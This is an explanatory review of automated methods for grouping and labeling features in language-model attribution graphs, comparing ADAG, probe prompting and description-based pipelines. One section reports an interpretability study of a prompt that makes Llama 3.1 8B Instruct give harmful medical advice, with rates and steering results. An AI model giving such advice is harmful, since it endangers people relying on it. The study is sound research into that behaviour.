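input attribution of t = eₜ · ∂v/∂eₜ

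output contribution to k = v × ∂yₖ/∂v

The derivatives come from the linear replacement model, as they do for the edges of an attribution graph. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3, and each unit of activation raises the logit for "Austin" by 0.5 and lowers the one for "Dallas" by 0.2. Its output contributions are +1.5 for "Austin" and −0.6 for "Dallas".

Neurons in this model can also have negative activations. Choi and colleagues found a neuron that activates positively on phrases such as "east coast" and negatively on text about the Pacific Northwest. At an activation of −3, the neuron in the example would have contributions of −1.5 and +0.6. The profile therefore records the neuron's effects on these prompts, which a single label for both signs could not do.

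Profiles are also useful because a neuron's causes and effects may be far from the token where it fires. For each layer, the researchers found the neuron that contributed most to the output and counted the tokens between it and the output. The distances were greater in early layers, which means that many early neurons influence the answer from distant tokens.

On the input side, most of the attribution in later layers went to the special token that marks the start of the text. The researchers suspect this is related to the way idle attention heads attend to the first token. They left this token out of the input profiles because it carries no information about the prompt. This is sensible, but it means a typical late neuron's input profile covers less than half of what drives the neuron.

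Like the standard attribution graph, the profiles leave out the QK circuits. The researchers suggest adding a third profile to cover them but have not yet built one.

### Comparing two profiles

ADAG next measures how similar each pair of neurons is. It treats each half of a profile as a vector and calculates the cosine similarity, which gives two numbers per pair, one for inputs and one for outputs. ADAG replaces negative values with 0 and takes the harmonic mean:

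similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the input similarity and b the output similarity after that replacement. If either is 0, the result is 0.

If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.6, the harmonic mean gives a combined similarity of 0.72, close to the ordinary mean of 0.75. The two methods differ much more when the input and output similarities disagree. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", with an input similarity of 0.9, but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, giving an output similarity of −0.4. Their ordinary mean is 0.25, which would count as some evidence for grouping them, but their combined similarity is 0.

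The researchers also tried the ordinary mean. Since it can be negative, and the next step requires values between 0 and 1, they tested two ways to adjust it. One replaces negative means with 0, which leaves the example pair at 0.25. The other adds 1 and divides by 2, which raises that pair to 0.625 and gives two neurons with nothing in common a value of 0.5.

The harmonic mean also favors pairs that match moderately well on both halves over pairs that match closely on only one, which suits a supernode because its members should play the same role. For example, similarities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18.

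### Sorting the neurons into groups

The similarities form a network in which every neuron has a link of some strength to every other. Spectral clustering divides the network into a chosen number of groups, k, with strong links inside the groups and weak links between them. Checking every possible division would take far too long, so the method uses an approximation. If A is the matrix of similarities and D is a diagonal matrix holding each neuron's total similarity to all the others, it computes the normalized Laplacian

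L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

and finds the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each neuron has one entry in each eigenvector, and these entries serve as its coordinates. Neurons with strong links to one another end up close together, so an ordinary clustering method can separate them.

The researchers also tested the simpler, unnormalized Laplacian, D − A. Without normalization, the clustering could produce one huge group and many groups of a single neuron. Suppose the link strengths of all the neurons add up to 100. One cut separates a single neuron whose links total 0.3. Another splits the network into halves of 50 each and breaks links worth 2. The first cut scores lower, and so better, under the unnormalized version because it breaks less. The normalized version divides the broken links by each side's total and adds the results. This gives about 1 for the first cut (0.3/0.3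 + 0.3/99.7) and 0.08 for the second (2/50 + 2/50), so the even split scores better.

To compare these versions, the researchers measured how balanced the group sizes were and how often a group mixed neurons whose output contributions had opposite signs. They also calculated a silhouette score, which shows how cohesive the groups are. For each neuron,

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other members of its own group and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. With distances of 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 0.75. The harmonic mean mixed signs least often and still gave balanced and cohesive groups, so the researchers chose it.

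The method's success at separating signs is partly built in, because it sets the similarity of any pair with opposite outputs to 0. The separation is still useful, since a group containing both promoters and suppressors of "Austin" might have almost no net effect on the answer, and no short label could describe it well. None of the three measures shows whether the groups correspond to real steps in the model's computation.

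ADAG forms its groups from the circuits for a whole set of prompts, so the same group can appear in many graphs. This lets researchers track a group's strength from prompt to prompt, which is an advantage over grouping each graph separately. But the groups can't be tailored to each prompt the way human analysts tailor theirs.

### Writing the labels

Each group gets a label for its inputs, a label for its outputs and a short name that combines them:

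1. For the input label, an explainer reads prompts in which the tokens with the highest attribution are highlighted. It writes 20 candidate labels.
2. A simulator reads each candidate and predicts the attribution of every token. ADAG keeps the candidate whose predictions have the highest correlation with the real values.
3. For the output label, another explainer reads prompts with possible next tokens and a score for each, from −10 (strongly suppressed) to 10 (strongly promoted). Another simulator predicts these scores from the candidate labels, and ADAG again uses the correlation.
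4. A stronger language model reads both labels for every group and gives each group a distinctive name of a few words. If a group suppresses outputs, its name takes the form "not[southern capitals]".

For Llama, the input explainer and simulator are small models that Choi and colleagues trained to describe single neurons. The simulator learned to predict where a neuron fires, but ADAG uses it to predict which words make a group fire. For models with a different tokenizer, ADAG uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to write the input labels.

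Small choices affect the results. The researchers tried several thresholds for highlighting tokens, and the most selective one worked best. Raising the number of candidates from 5 to 20 also improved the scores substantially. Choi and colleagues had found the same for single neurons, where the best score rose quickly with the first few extra candidates and then leveled off.

### Are the labels as good as a human expert's?

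To test the labels separately from the grouping, the researchers used eight groups that people had made for the Dallas circuit. A human expert and the explainer received the same information and described each group's inputs and outputs. The simulators then scored all the descriptions:

| Group | Input: human | Input: model | Output: human | Output: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
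| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| state | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| **Mean** | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

On inputs, the model and the expert averaged almost the same (0.774 and 0.779), but the expert did better on "Texas" and all three "say" groups. No single word in the prompt names what these groups represent, which may make their inputs harder to describe. On outputs, the model averaged 0.812 and the expert 0.648. The model did better on seven of the eight groups and tied on the other.

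The model had an advantage, however, because its figures are for the best of 20 candidates. Suppose all 20 were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best would still score about 0.19 above the average, which is more than the model's lead of 0.164 on outputs. Real candidates also differ in quality, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole lead. On inputs, the model's best candidate matched the expert, so a typical candidate would probably have scored lower than the expert.

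Choi and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on 100 single neurons. Their expert wrote about three labels per neuron, with access to the simulator's scores, and the model wrote 25. For each neuron, they rescored the best label from each side on new text. The model averaged 0.61 and the expert 0.55. With a different simulator that had not been specially trained for the task, the model's average fell to 0.38 and the expert's to 0.34. The drop shows how much an absolute score depends on the simulator.

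A high score also doesn't guarantee a useful label. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator may learn patterns that people can't interpret and so give higher scores to less readable labels. The research group EleutherAI says that scoring by correlation can also favor labels that are too broad. If a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word stop" can still score highly.

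Some of ADAG's input labels for the capitals questions are hard to read. The label for the group named "Dallas Texas" refers to mentions of locations but lists "hard drinks" and "visited" as examples alongside "Dallas". Another label begins with "mustacheardownloader", which isn't a word. The short names are clearer because the last model can ignore this noise and rely on the output labels.

The names aren't fully stable either. Two published lists give different names for the same 64 groups. Most of the differences are trivial, such as "Dallas Texas" and "Texas Dallas", but group 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one list and "state tokens" in the other.

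### The capitals circuit

The researchers then ran the pipeline on the 50 questions about state capitals, sorting the neurons into 64 groups. For the Dallas question, they set one group at a time to zero and recorded the model's answer. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%.

Of the 25 groups tested on this question, 22 made little difference when removed, leaving "Austin" at 94% or more. Many of these were named after other places, such as "Hawaii Hilo" and "Iowa Cedar Rapids". Removing "Dallas Texas" cut "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Since "Oklahoma" is also the first word of "Oklahoma City", the model seems to have still predicted a capital but lost information about which state it should be in. Removing "capital city first token" had the opposite effect, and the model answered with the state, "Texas", at 93.4%. Removing a suppressor,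 "not[southern capitals]", raised "Austin" slightly, to 98.4%.

These results fit the names well and agree with the circuit that Arora and colleagues built by hand. However, the hand-built circuit has separate groups for "Dallas" and "Texas", while ADAG combines them. Its graph therefore can't show the step from city to state, which the two-step account of the answer depends on. ADAG probably combines them because "Dallas" and "Texas" neurons have similar profiles. Both depend on the word "Dallas" and favor answers connected with Texas, and a profile doesn't record which neuron acts first.

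The researchers repeated the ablations on two other questions, with mixed results:

| Correct answer | Top answer without "capital city first token" | Effect of removing the group for the city and its state |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | Texas (93.4%) | "Austin" falls to 52.7% but stays first |
| Sacramento | California (87.1%) | "Sacramento" stays first at 89.1% |
| Atlanta | Georgia (96.5%) | "Atlanta" falls to 5.5%; "Georgia" is first at 75.8% |

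Removing the "capital city first token" group led the model to name the state on all three questions. The effects of removing groups for particular places were less predictable. Removing "Los Angeles California" hardly mattered, since "Sacramento" stayed at about 93% or 94% after most of the other removals. The model must also get the state from other groups, or from neurons that the circuit leaves out.

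The model tends to answer "Georgia" to the Atlanta question, and it gave that answer a probability of about 63% after the removals that had the least effect. Removing "state name bias" made the correct answer the most likely, at 43.6% to 34.0%, as the group's name suggests. But removing "Georgia Savannah" raised "Georgia" to 75.8%, which few people would predict from the name. That group seems to help the model find Georgia's capital more than it helps it say "Georgia".

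ADAG also worked on Qwen3 32B, a model about four times as large, and the researchers found the circuit there cleaner. Removing the group labeled "Austin Dallas capital" reduced the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 2.6%. Removing the group labeled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced it to 1.0%, although that label doesn't describe Austin. The researchers themselves described this second group as a broad one for capitals, which fits the experiment much better than the automatic label.

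### Many small contributions to an addition

The addition study was much larger. It covered 10,000 problems, every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, and ADAG sorted the neurons into 256 groups. Tracing all the circuits took about six hours on four GPUs, so the tracing itself is no longer an obstacle to studying a whole task.

To check the groups, the researchers plotted each group's attribution for every pair of numbers. A group named "sums near 42" was active mainly when the sum was around 40 or 140, and another was active mainly when the sum was even. ADAG found these patterns without instructions on what to look for, and they agree with earlier evidence that the model adds by combining many rough rules.

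For 18 + 24, removing or doubling any one of more than fifty groups never changed the model's top answer, 42. Removing "correct large addition" caused the largest drop of any removal, leaving the probability of 42 at 70.3%. Removing "sums near 42" left it at 93.8%, about the same as most other removals, and doubling that group lowered it to 89.1%. If the model adds by pooling many rules, no single group may be essential, and testing the account would require removing several groups together. These ablations don't disprove the group names, but they provide little support for them. The charts are the best evidence for the groups, but few other tasks allow such charts. High label scores wouldn't be enough to confirm the names, because Patel and colleagues found with a different pipeline that labels for addition groups can score well while missing the known mechanism.

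### Groups linked to harmful medical advice

The ADAG paper also investigates why a known prompt sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice. Earlier researchers had tested about 150 versions of the prompt, all similar in meaning. Some versions never produced harmful advice, while one did so in 88.5% of answers. ADAG traced a circuit for each version at the point just before the model begins its answer and sorted the neurons into 20 groups.

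Two groups stood out. One, which ADAG linked to redirecting the user towards safety, was stronger on versions that produced less harmful advice (correlation −0.70). The other responded to a non-medical word in the prompt, and its correlation with harmful advice was +0.71.

To test whether the groups cause the behavior or only correlate with it, the researchers steered each group on the original prompt. They generated 50 answers at a time and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge them. Without steering, 28% were harmful. Removing the group with the positive correlation cut this to 12%, and doubling it raised the rate sharply. Removing the safety group also raised the rate sharply, while doubling it had a small effect, within the margin of error. So both groups influence the answer in the directions the correlations suggested. However, steering also made some answers incoherent. Removing the safety group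 raised the incoherent share from 5% to about a fifth.

The other groups show why steering was necessary, since their names and correlations alone would have been misleading. Harmful answers became more common whether the researchers removed or doubled the group with the strongest correlation, +0.74. Removing another group eliminated harmful answers, even though its name, which was about deflecting to safety, and its correlation of −0.57 suggested that removing it would make the advice worse.

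The exact rates also depend on the judge. The prompt's original publication reported a harmful-answer rate of 5.5%, about a fifth of the rate here, using a different judge and different instructions. Comparisons between steered and unsteered answers are more reliable than the rates, because the same judge graded both.

### Choices that people made

ADAG runs without a person in the loop once people have chosen its settings. They chose 64 groups for capitals, 256 for addition and 20 for medical advice. A larger number might have separated "Dallas" from "Texas", but it could also have split other groups that belong together. People also set how much influence a neuron needs to enter the circuit and how many connections to draw. The published capitals graph shows only the 50 strongest edges between groups and leaves out any group that has none of these edges.

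The choice of prompts matters more, because ADAG compares neurons only by what they do on those prompts. Every question in the capitals set has the same form, so two neurons that both promote state names there will look alike even if they do unrelated things in ordinary text. The labels likewise describe only what a group does when the model answers questions about capitals. To learn what the group does elsewhere, a researcher would have to run the pipeline again on other prompts.

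## Do simpler ways of grouping graph nodes work as well?

Standard clustering algorithms did much worse than the purpose-built method that *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses on the same data. When three standard algorithms each produced 64 groups, between 10% and 23% of the pairs of neurons that shared a group had opposite effects on every output, compared with almost none for ADAG's method.

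Two other methods do not use attribution profiles. Probe prompting runs the model on a few extra sentences and sorts its features by fixed rules. A pipeline by Patel and colleagues gives short feature descriptions to a language model, which groups the features. Unlike ADAG, both methods work on one graph at a time.

### Sorting features with probe prompts

A single prompt often leaves a feature's role unclear. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, give the example of a feature that fires on the word "is". It might detect that word, or it might promote whatever the model is about to write. Their method, which Birardi first published in November 2025, separates such cases in four steps:

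1. A language model picks out the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five probes, which are sentences with similar wording but different content. For the Dallas prompt, they include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas".
2. The software runs the model on the probes and records how strongly each feature fires on each word.
3. Fixed thresholds give each feature one of four roles, depending on where it peaks, how consistently it peaks there and how widely its activity spreads.
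4. Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode.

Two of the roles, dictionary and concept, are semantic. A dictionary feature peaks on the same content word in every probe, such as "iPhone". A concept feature peaks on several related words, such as "Edward", "Hopper" and the title of Hopper's painting *Nighthawks*. A relationship feature is active across the whole sentence and gets a name such as "(capital) related". A say-X feature sits in a later layer and peaks on function words such as "is" and "the". The software names it after the nearest content word within seven tokens, usually to the right.

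One feature in layer 20 fires only weakly on the Dallas prompt, on the final "is". On a probe that ends "for a state is the capital city", its activation reaches about 63 on the "the" before "capital", so the rules name it "Say (capital)". But it also fires on "is" just before "Austin", so "Say a capital" might be a better name. The rules can't produce that name because they can only use words that appear in the text.

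The names can also be too narrow. Fifteen features were named "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in the Oakland graph. Birardi and Paulo count these as appropriate changes, since each name fits its own prompt. But a feature that helps with both answers isn't specific to Austin. The rules can't detect this because the probes for the Dallas prompt don't mention any other capital.

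Moving any one of the main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of the features. Four roles may be too few, because three statistical methods for finding natural clusters in the same measurements gave 8, 10 and 13 clusters.

### Do the groups cover more of the graph?

The Dallas graph for Gemma-2 2B has 1,182 features, and probe prompting put 458 of them into eight groups. If every ungrouped feature counts as an error, the grouped graph has a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human annotation of the same prompt has a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. Across all 82 graphs in the study, probe prompting averaged 0.89 and 0.69 on these two measures.

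This is only weak evidence that the software groups features better, because the human annotator used only 21 features. Including more features usually raises both scores, however badly the software groups them. In the 2025 version of the paper, three different groupings of the same features from a graph about Michael Jordan had nearly the same completeness (0.81) and replacement score (0.49).

That experiment was a comparison with geometric clustering, which the 2026 version doesn't repeat. One baseline clustered features by cosine similarity and the other by how close together their layers are:

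| Measure | Probe prompting | Cosine similarity | Nearby layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a group's features that peak on the same token | 0.425 | 0.183 | 0.301 |
| Similarity of activation patterns within groups | 0.762 | 0.130 | 0.415 |
| Silhouette score | 0.124 | −0.386 | 0.707 |

Probe prompting did best on the first two measures, but these are close to what it uses to form its groups. It names many features after the token on which they peak, so features in the same group tend to share a peak. Similarly, clustering by layer had by far the best silhouette score because it treats features in nearby layers as close together. The comparison used only one graph and measures that favor one method or the other, so it can't show which groups are better.

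### Swapping one answer for another

The swap tests in the 2026 version are much stronger evidence. To swap Colorado for Michigan, for example, Birardi and Paulo start from the prompt about the state containing Colorado Springs. They suppress features from the groups for Colorado and amplify features from the groups for Michigan, which come from a graph about Detroit. The swap succeeds if the model names Lansing, as it did in this case. Attention isn't frozen during the test, so the graph doesn't guarantee the result.

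They ran about 45,000 interventions on four kinds of question: state capitals, the authors of books, the founders of companies and the first names of painters. Each question involves three concepts. For capitals, these are the city in the prompt, the state as the middle step and the capital as the answer. The table gives the share of successful swaps:

| Questions | Best setting for each pair | All three concepts | Middle step and answer | Random features | Most influential features |
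|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 31.5% | 43.6% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors | 77.8% | 5.6% | 66.7% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders | 41.7% | 23.5% | 34.1% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 18.9% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The best-setting figures count a pair as a success if any attempt worked. For each pair, the researchers tried all seven combinations of the three concepts and searched for a better steering strength when the usual one failed. The next two columns each use one combination at a fixed strength, so their figures are closer to what an analyst could expect without trying many settings.

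The random sets had the same number of features in each layer as the labeled ones and got several attempts per pair, though fewer than the labeled features did. Their figure for capitals is puzzlingly low. Another table in the paper gives 4.6% for single random sets at the usual strength, and the best of three sets can't do worse than that under the same scoring rule. Either figure is far below the result for labeled features, so the labels clearly carry information about capitals, authors and founders. The evidence for painters is weak. On the 56 pairs that allow a direct comparison, labeled features succeeded 16.1% of the time and the most influential features 7.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

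The scoring is also lenient. One attempt to replace the painter Georges Seurat with Claude Monet counted as a success, even though the probability of "Claude" never rose above about 6% and "Georges" remained more likely.

A correctly named group of features can still be the wrong one to steer. Swaps were usually less likely to work when the researchers also steered the features for the concept in the prompt. For authors, the success rate fell from 66.7% to 5.6% when they added the features for the book's character. These features seem to represent what the model has read, so amplifying them pulls the answer towards the character instead of the author.

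Random features removed the original answer surprisingly often, but they almost never produced the intended new one. On questions about capitals, they removed the original answer in 83.4% of cases, compared with 92.8% for the labeled features. On the other three kinds of question, they removed it more often than the labeled features did. So if an answer disappears when an analyst strongly suppresses a group, that is weak evidence that the group's label is right.

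### Probe prompting against human groups

The study had a human annotation only for the Dallas graph, so to compare human and automatic groups, Birardi and Paulo kept Texas as the target and used each of the other 49 states as a source. Amplifying the automatic groups for Dallas made the model output "Austin" for 40 states, and amplifying the human groups did so for 38. When they shuffled the names of the human groups, no swap worked.

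The human and automatic groups work about equally well for steering, but the human groups needed far fewer features, with an average of 4 amplified per attempt compared with about 97 for the automatic groups. An analyst who wants to know which features matter learns more from the human annotation.

An early mistake in the controls shows how much the labels contribute. The researchers meant to amplify the 100 most influential Dallas features as one unlabeled set, but their software used probe prompting's labels to choose subsets of them. The success rate was 69%. When they fixed this and amplified the same 100 features together, it fell to 12%. Some of the difference may come from having seven subsets to try instead of one set.

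Several of the failed swaps had clear causes. Replacing Windows with Oculus produced "Rift", the name of the product, because the features in the "company" groups represented products. When the target was Kansas, the model sometimes named the wrong Kansas city. The method also failed on a French prompt about opposites because its list of function words was in English. Adding French words fixed that case, but someone has to prepare a list for every language.

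### Having a language model read the descriptions

Patel and colleagues asked what the simplest useful pipeline would look like. For each feature in a pruned graph, GPT-5 mini reads five texts that activate the feature, along with the tokens it promotes and suppresses, and writes a short description. The same model then groups the descriptions in three phases:

1. **Propose:** It reads the 50 most influential features, names some groups and assigns features to them. It can leave a feature ungrouped.
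2. **Fill:** It reads the other features in batches of 50 and assigns each one to an existing group or leaves it out. It rarely creates a new group at this stage.
3. **Refine:** It removes irrelevant groups, merges equivalent ones, improves unclear names and moves misplaced features.

The most important instruction is to distinguish features that represent a concept from features that predict it. If a feature fires on content words, such as "Texas", its description names the concept. If it fires on words such as "in" or "the" and the same kind of content consistently follows, its description begins with "say". For example, one feature in the Dallas graph fires on prepositions and articles before place names and promotes "Beijing" and "Canberra", so its description is "say capital city".

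The pipeline never puts the two kinds in one group. On the Dallas prompt, "Texas" features help the model find the right answer, while "say Texas" features push it towards a wrong one. A group containing both would hide this difference. The pipeline also keeps "suppress X" separate for the same reason.

Other instructions deal with words with several meanings. For example, the Dallas graph contains a feature for "capital" in the financial sense, and a group for such features would be named "capital (general)" to distinguish it from capital cities.

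Some of the pipeline's instructions could make it do less well on kinds of prompt that its designers didn't have in mind. In the first phase, GPT-5 mini must not create groups for grammatical patterns "under any circumstances". That removes clutter from a graph about capitals, but it could also remove the features that matter when a prompt tests whether the model continues "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". The instructions also recommend keeping groups for neighboring states and competing languages, which are relevant to several of the test prompts.

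Annotating a heavily pruned graph with about 80 nodes costs 3 to 6 cents, and annotating a denser one with about 585 nodes costs about 60 cents. At these prices, Patel and colleagues could annotate 1,000 graphs and have another model pick out the interesting ones.

### Are these groups better than human ones?

Patel and colleagues used two tests to compare their groups with those in the 15 human-annotated graphs from circuit-tracer. In both, a language model first describes each group from its members' descriptions. For feature detection, a judge reads the group's description and ten feature descriptions, then picks the one feature that belongs to the group. For text detection, the judge reads ten texts and picks the five that activate features in the group. The wrong options come from ungrouped features in the same graph.

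| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 |
| Pipeline, top 200 features | 81.9% | 81.7% | 88.5 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – |

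The pipeline's apparently large lead on feature detection may partly reflect how the test works. The pipeline groups features by comparing their descriptions, and the test checks whether those descriptions match. Human analysts also consider a feature's role on the prompt, so a Houston neuron could end up in the hand-made "Dallas" group for Llama. Such a choice would probably lower their score on this test, even if it was right.

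The way the test chooses wrong options also puts human groups at a disadvantage. People grouped only about 34 features per graph, so they probably left out many that belonged. Suppose a graph has 585 features, 12 of them about Texas, and the annotator groups three of the 12. The other nine remain among the 551 ungrouped features. If the test draws nine wrong options at random from those 551, there is about a 14% chance that at least one is also about Texas, which gives the judge more than one good answer. When the pipeline processes the whole graph, it should put nearly all the Texas features in the group, so this problem mostly disappears.

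This may partly explain why feature detection rises from 81.9% to 93.4% when the pipeline uses all features instead of the top 200. It can't be the whole reason, because text detection draws its wrong options from the same pool and its score barely changed. The fairest comparison is with the top 50 or 100 features, where the groups are closest in size to the human ones.

Text detection is a better test because it gives the judge the activating texts themselves, and the pipeline and the human annotators are about equal on it. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human groups scored slightly higher, at 72.0% compared with 70.9% for the pipeline's. The gap on feature detection was about as large with Haiku and with Gemini 2.5 Flash as with GPT-5 mini, so the choice of judge doesn't explain it.

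So the pipeline forms groups about as coherent as human ones. Neither test measures whether the groups correspond to steps in the model's computation.

### Finding the middle step

To test that, Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. The pipeline formed a group for the middle step in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the graph contained features for the middle step but the pipeline didn't group them, and in the third, the graph had no such features.

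This is an impressive result for a few cents per graph, but GPT-5 mini also had the prompt and the model's top three predictions, and it can link Dallas to Texas without the graph. Its instructions are to take group names from the feature descriptions, but it had the prompt when it wrote those descriptions too. The prompt may therefore have made it more likely to produce a "Texas" group. The best check would be to run the pipeline on a set of graphs without a middle step and see whether it invents one. This test included only one such graph, and the pipeline did not invent a middle step for it.

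Steering gives some independent support. When Patel and colleagues set the middle-step group to zero, the probability of the correct answer generally fell, and when they doubled the group's activity, it generally rose, whether or not the model had originally answered correctly. The rise is more convincing evidence than the fall, because Birardi and Paulo could easily remove an answer by suppressing random features, although they used larger sets and stronger suppression. Patel and colleagues don't report the effect of doubling random features, a comparison that would have made the test more informative.

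### Where descriptions are not enough

The pipeline built by Patel and colleagues clearly failed on arithmetic. Earlier work had found that models add numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition prompts and had a language model classify the names of the 1,885 groups it produced. About 65% of the groups were named after parts of the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and 29% after the output of a number. Only 12, less than 1%, had names describing an arithmetic mechanism.

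The groups still scored well on a sample of 20 of these graphs, with 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. But a group of features for the digit 4 can be coherent and easy to recognize without helping explain how the model adds. High scores on these tests therefore can't show that an annotation has captured the mechanism.

The pipeline also works less well on raw neurons than on transcoder features. On the capitals prompts, it grouped 60.2% of the transcoder features but only 21.6% of the neurons. For a prompt about Burlington, it found a "Vermont" group among the transcoder features but not among the neurons. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't represent a clean concept. Alternatively, a neuron's role on a prompt might be clear from its connections but not from the texts that activate it most. The pipeline ignores connections, as well as each feature's layer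 and position.

Both simpler methods work best when each step in the computation corresponds to a word. "Texas" is such a step, and both methods give it its own group, whereas ADAG merged it with "Dallas". A step such as "the sum is near 42" has no single word, and ordinary texts that activate the feature may not reveal the pattern. ADAG found a group for that step by comparing what neurons do across thousands of sums.

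### Choosing between the methods

| | Spectral clustering (Arora and colleagues) | Probe prompting (Birardi and Paulo) | Reading descriptions (Patel and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence used** | Which input tokens drive each neuron and which outputs it affects, over a set of prompts | Where each feature fires in four or five probe sentences | Short descriptions based on activating texts and promoted tokens |
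| **Human choices** | Set of prompts, number of groups, attribution threshold | Role thresholds, list of function words, features to include | Instructions to the language model, pruning threshold |
| **Cost** | About 9 GPU-seconds per addition prompt for tracing, plus labeling | 14 to 24 minutes per graph on one GPU | About 3 to 60 cents per graph, plus making the graph |
| **Known failures** | Merges "Dallas" with "Texas"; forms many weak groups about other states | Names can be too narrow; poor results on painters; needs a new word list for each language | Misses arithmetic mechanisms; leaves most raw neurons ungrouped |

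No common benchmark ranks the three methods. All three papers analyze the Dallas question, but Arora and colleagues mainly used neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, while the other two teams each used a different kind of transcoder for Gemma-2 2B. Each team also judged its groups by its own measures. The swap test could serve as a shared measure, since Birardi and Paulo designed it to work with any grouping. ADAG doesn't depend on a particular way of tracing circuits, so a researcher could run all three methods on the same graphs and compare how many swaps succeed with the same number of features and attempts.

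## How does a language model write an account of a whole circuit or graph?

A reader given a set of labeled groups still has to work out how the model got from the prompt to its answer. The pipeline built by Arora and colleagues, for example, describes each group separately and leaves the reader to connect the descriptions. A language model can do some of this work by writing a narrative, which explains in connected sentences how information flows from the prompt to the output. It can also answer a specific question about a graph, such as whether a prediction depends on something irrelevant, or judge whether a graph is unusual enough for a person to look at.

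The risk in each case is that the writing model's account comes from its training instead of the graph. It can produce a sensible account of how a model might name a state capital without using the graph.

### From a labeled graph to four sentences

Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Oakland is" with "Sacramento", and its graph has four labeled groups. The edges between them, with invented numbers, are:

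- "Oakland" to "California": 5
- "California" to "say Sacramento": 3
- "Oakland" to "say Sacramento": 2
- "capital" to "say Sacramento": 1

The activation of "say Sacramento" is therefore 6, and each unit adds 1 to the logit for "Sacramento". Suppose also that a researcher replaced the California features with Texas ones, and the model answered "Austin". A language model with all this information might write the following narrative:

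| Sentence | What it rests on | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At the word "Oakland", features for that city become active. | A label and a position | The features may respond to any city near San Francisco |
| They activate features for California, which promote "say Sacramento". | Two edges | The edges come from the replacement model and hold only for this prompt |
| The California features influence which state's capital the model names. | An intervention | The swap may have worked only because it was unusually strong |
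| The model makes this connection because it knows that Oakland is in California. | The writer's own knowledge | The groups may be connected only because the two names often appear together |

The unsupported claim in the last sentence is the hardest to catch because Oakland is in California. The graph shows only that one group excites the other.

Suppose the writer adds, "The model must identify California before it can name Sacramento." If the next most likely answer has a logit of 2, this claim is false, even though every label and edge behind it is correct. Without the California features, "say Sacramento" would still have an activation of 3, from "Oakland" and "capital", so the model would still answer "Sacramento". The claim sounds plausible because it resembles a summary of the second and third sentences, and because the edge from "California" is the strongest one into "say Sacramento".

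The successful swap doesn't show that the California features are necessary either. Adding Texas features shows that information about a state can change the answer, but showing necessity requires removing the California features and seeing the answer fail. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, "Sacramento" remained the top answer after Arora and colleagues removed the group for Los Angeles and California.

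A writer can make a similar mistake with the word "combines", because two positive edges into a group might mean that it needs both inputs or that either is enough. The standard graph also freezes the attention patterns, so it provides no evidence for a sentence about why the model attended to "Oakland".

An honest writer who had only the four labels could write little more than the first sentence. A less careful writer could guess the edges from a knowledge of American geography and write the whole narrative except the result of the swap. Readers can therefore learn little about the evidence for an account from how well it is written.

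Some language models can also gather their own evidence for the account. The agents tested by Khan and colleagues receive a localized circuit, propose what each component does and run experiments to check. The stronger models usually based their hypotheses on the evidence, but often failed at testing them because their test plans were incomplete or their code didn't run. Khan and colleagues recommend rejecting even a plausible explanation until it has passed a causal test, and showing reviewers the failed experiments. Otherwise an account could present untested claims as confidently as tested ones.

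### When the writer checks its own narrative

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application that writes narratives for non-specialists. It traces circuits in OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using cross-layer transcoders with 512 features per layer. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that accepts images as well as text, labels each feature from the tokens that activate it most. The same model then writes the narrative from a summary of the most active features and a picture of the graph, which shows edges as lines of different thickness.

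Qwen next splits its narrative into separate claims. Software checks claims about numbers, features and connections against the stored data. Qwen judges whether more general claims are plausible given the data. Across the three kinds of circuit explanation, 297 of 308 claims (about 96%) passed.

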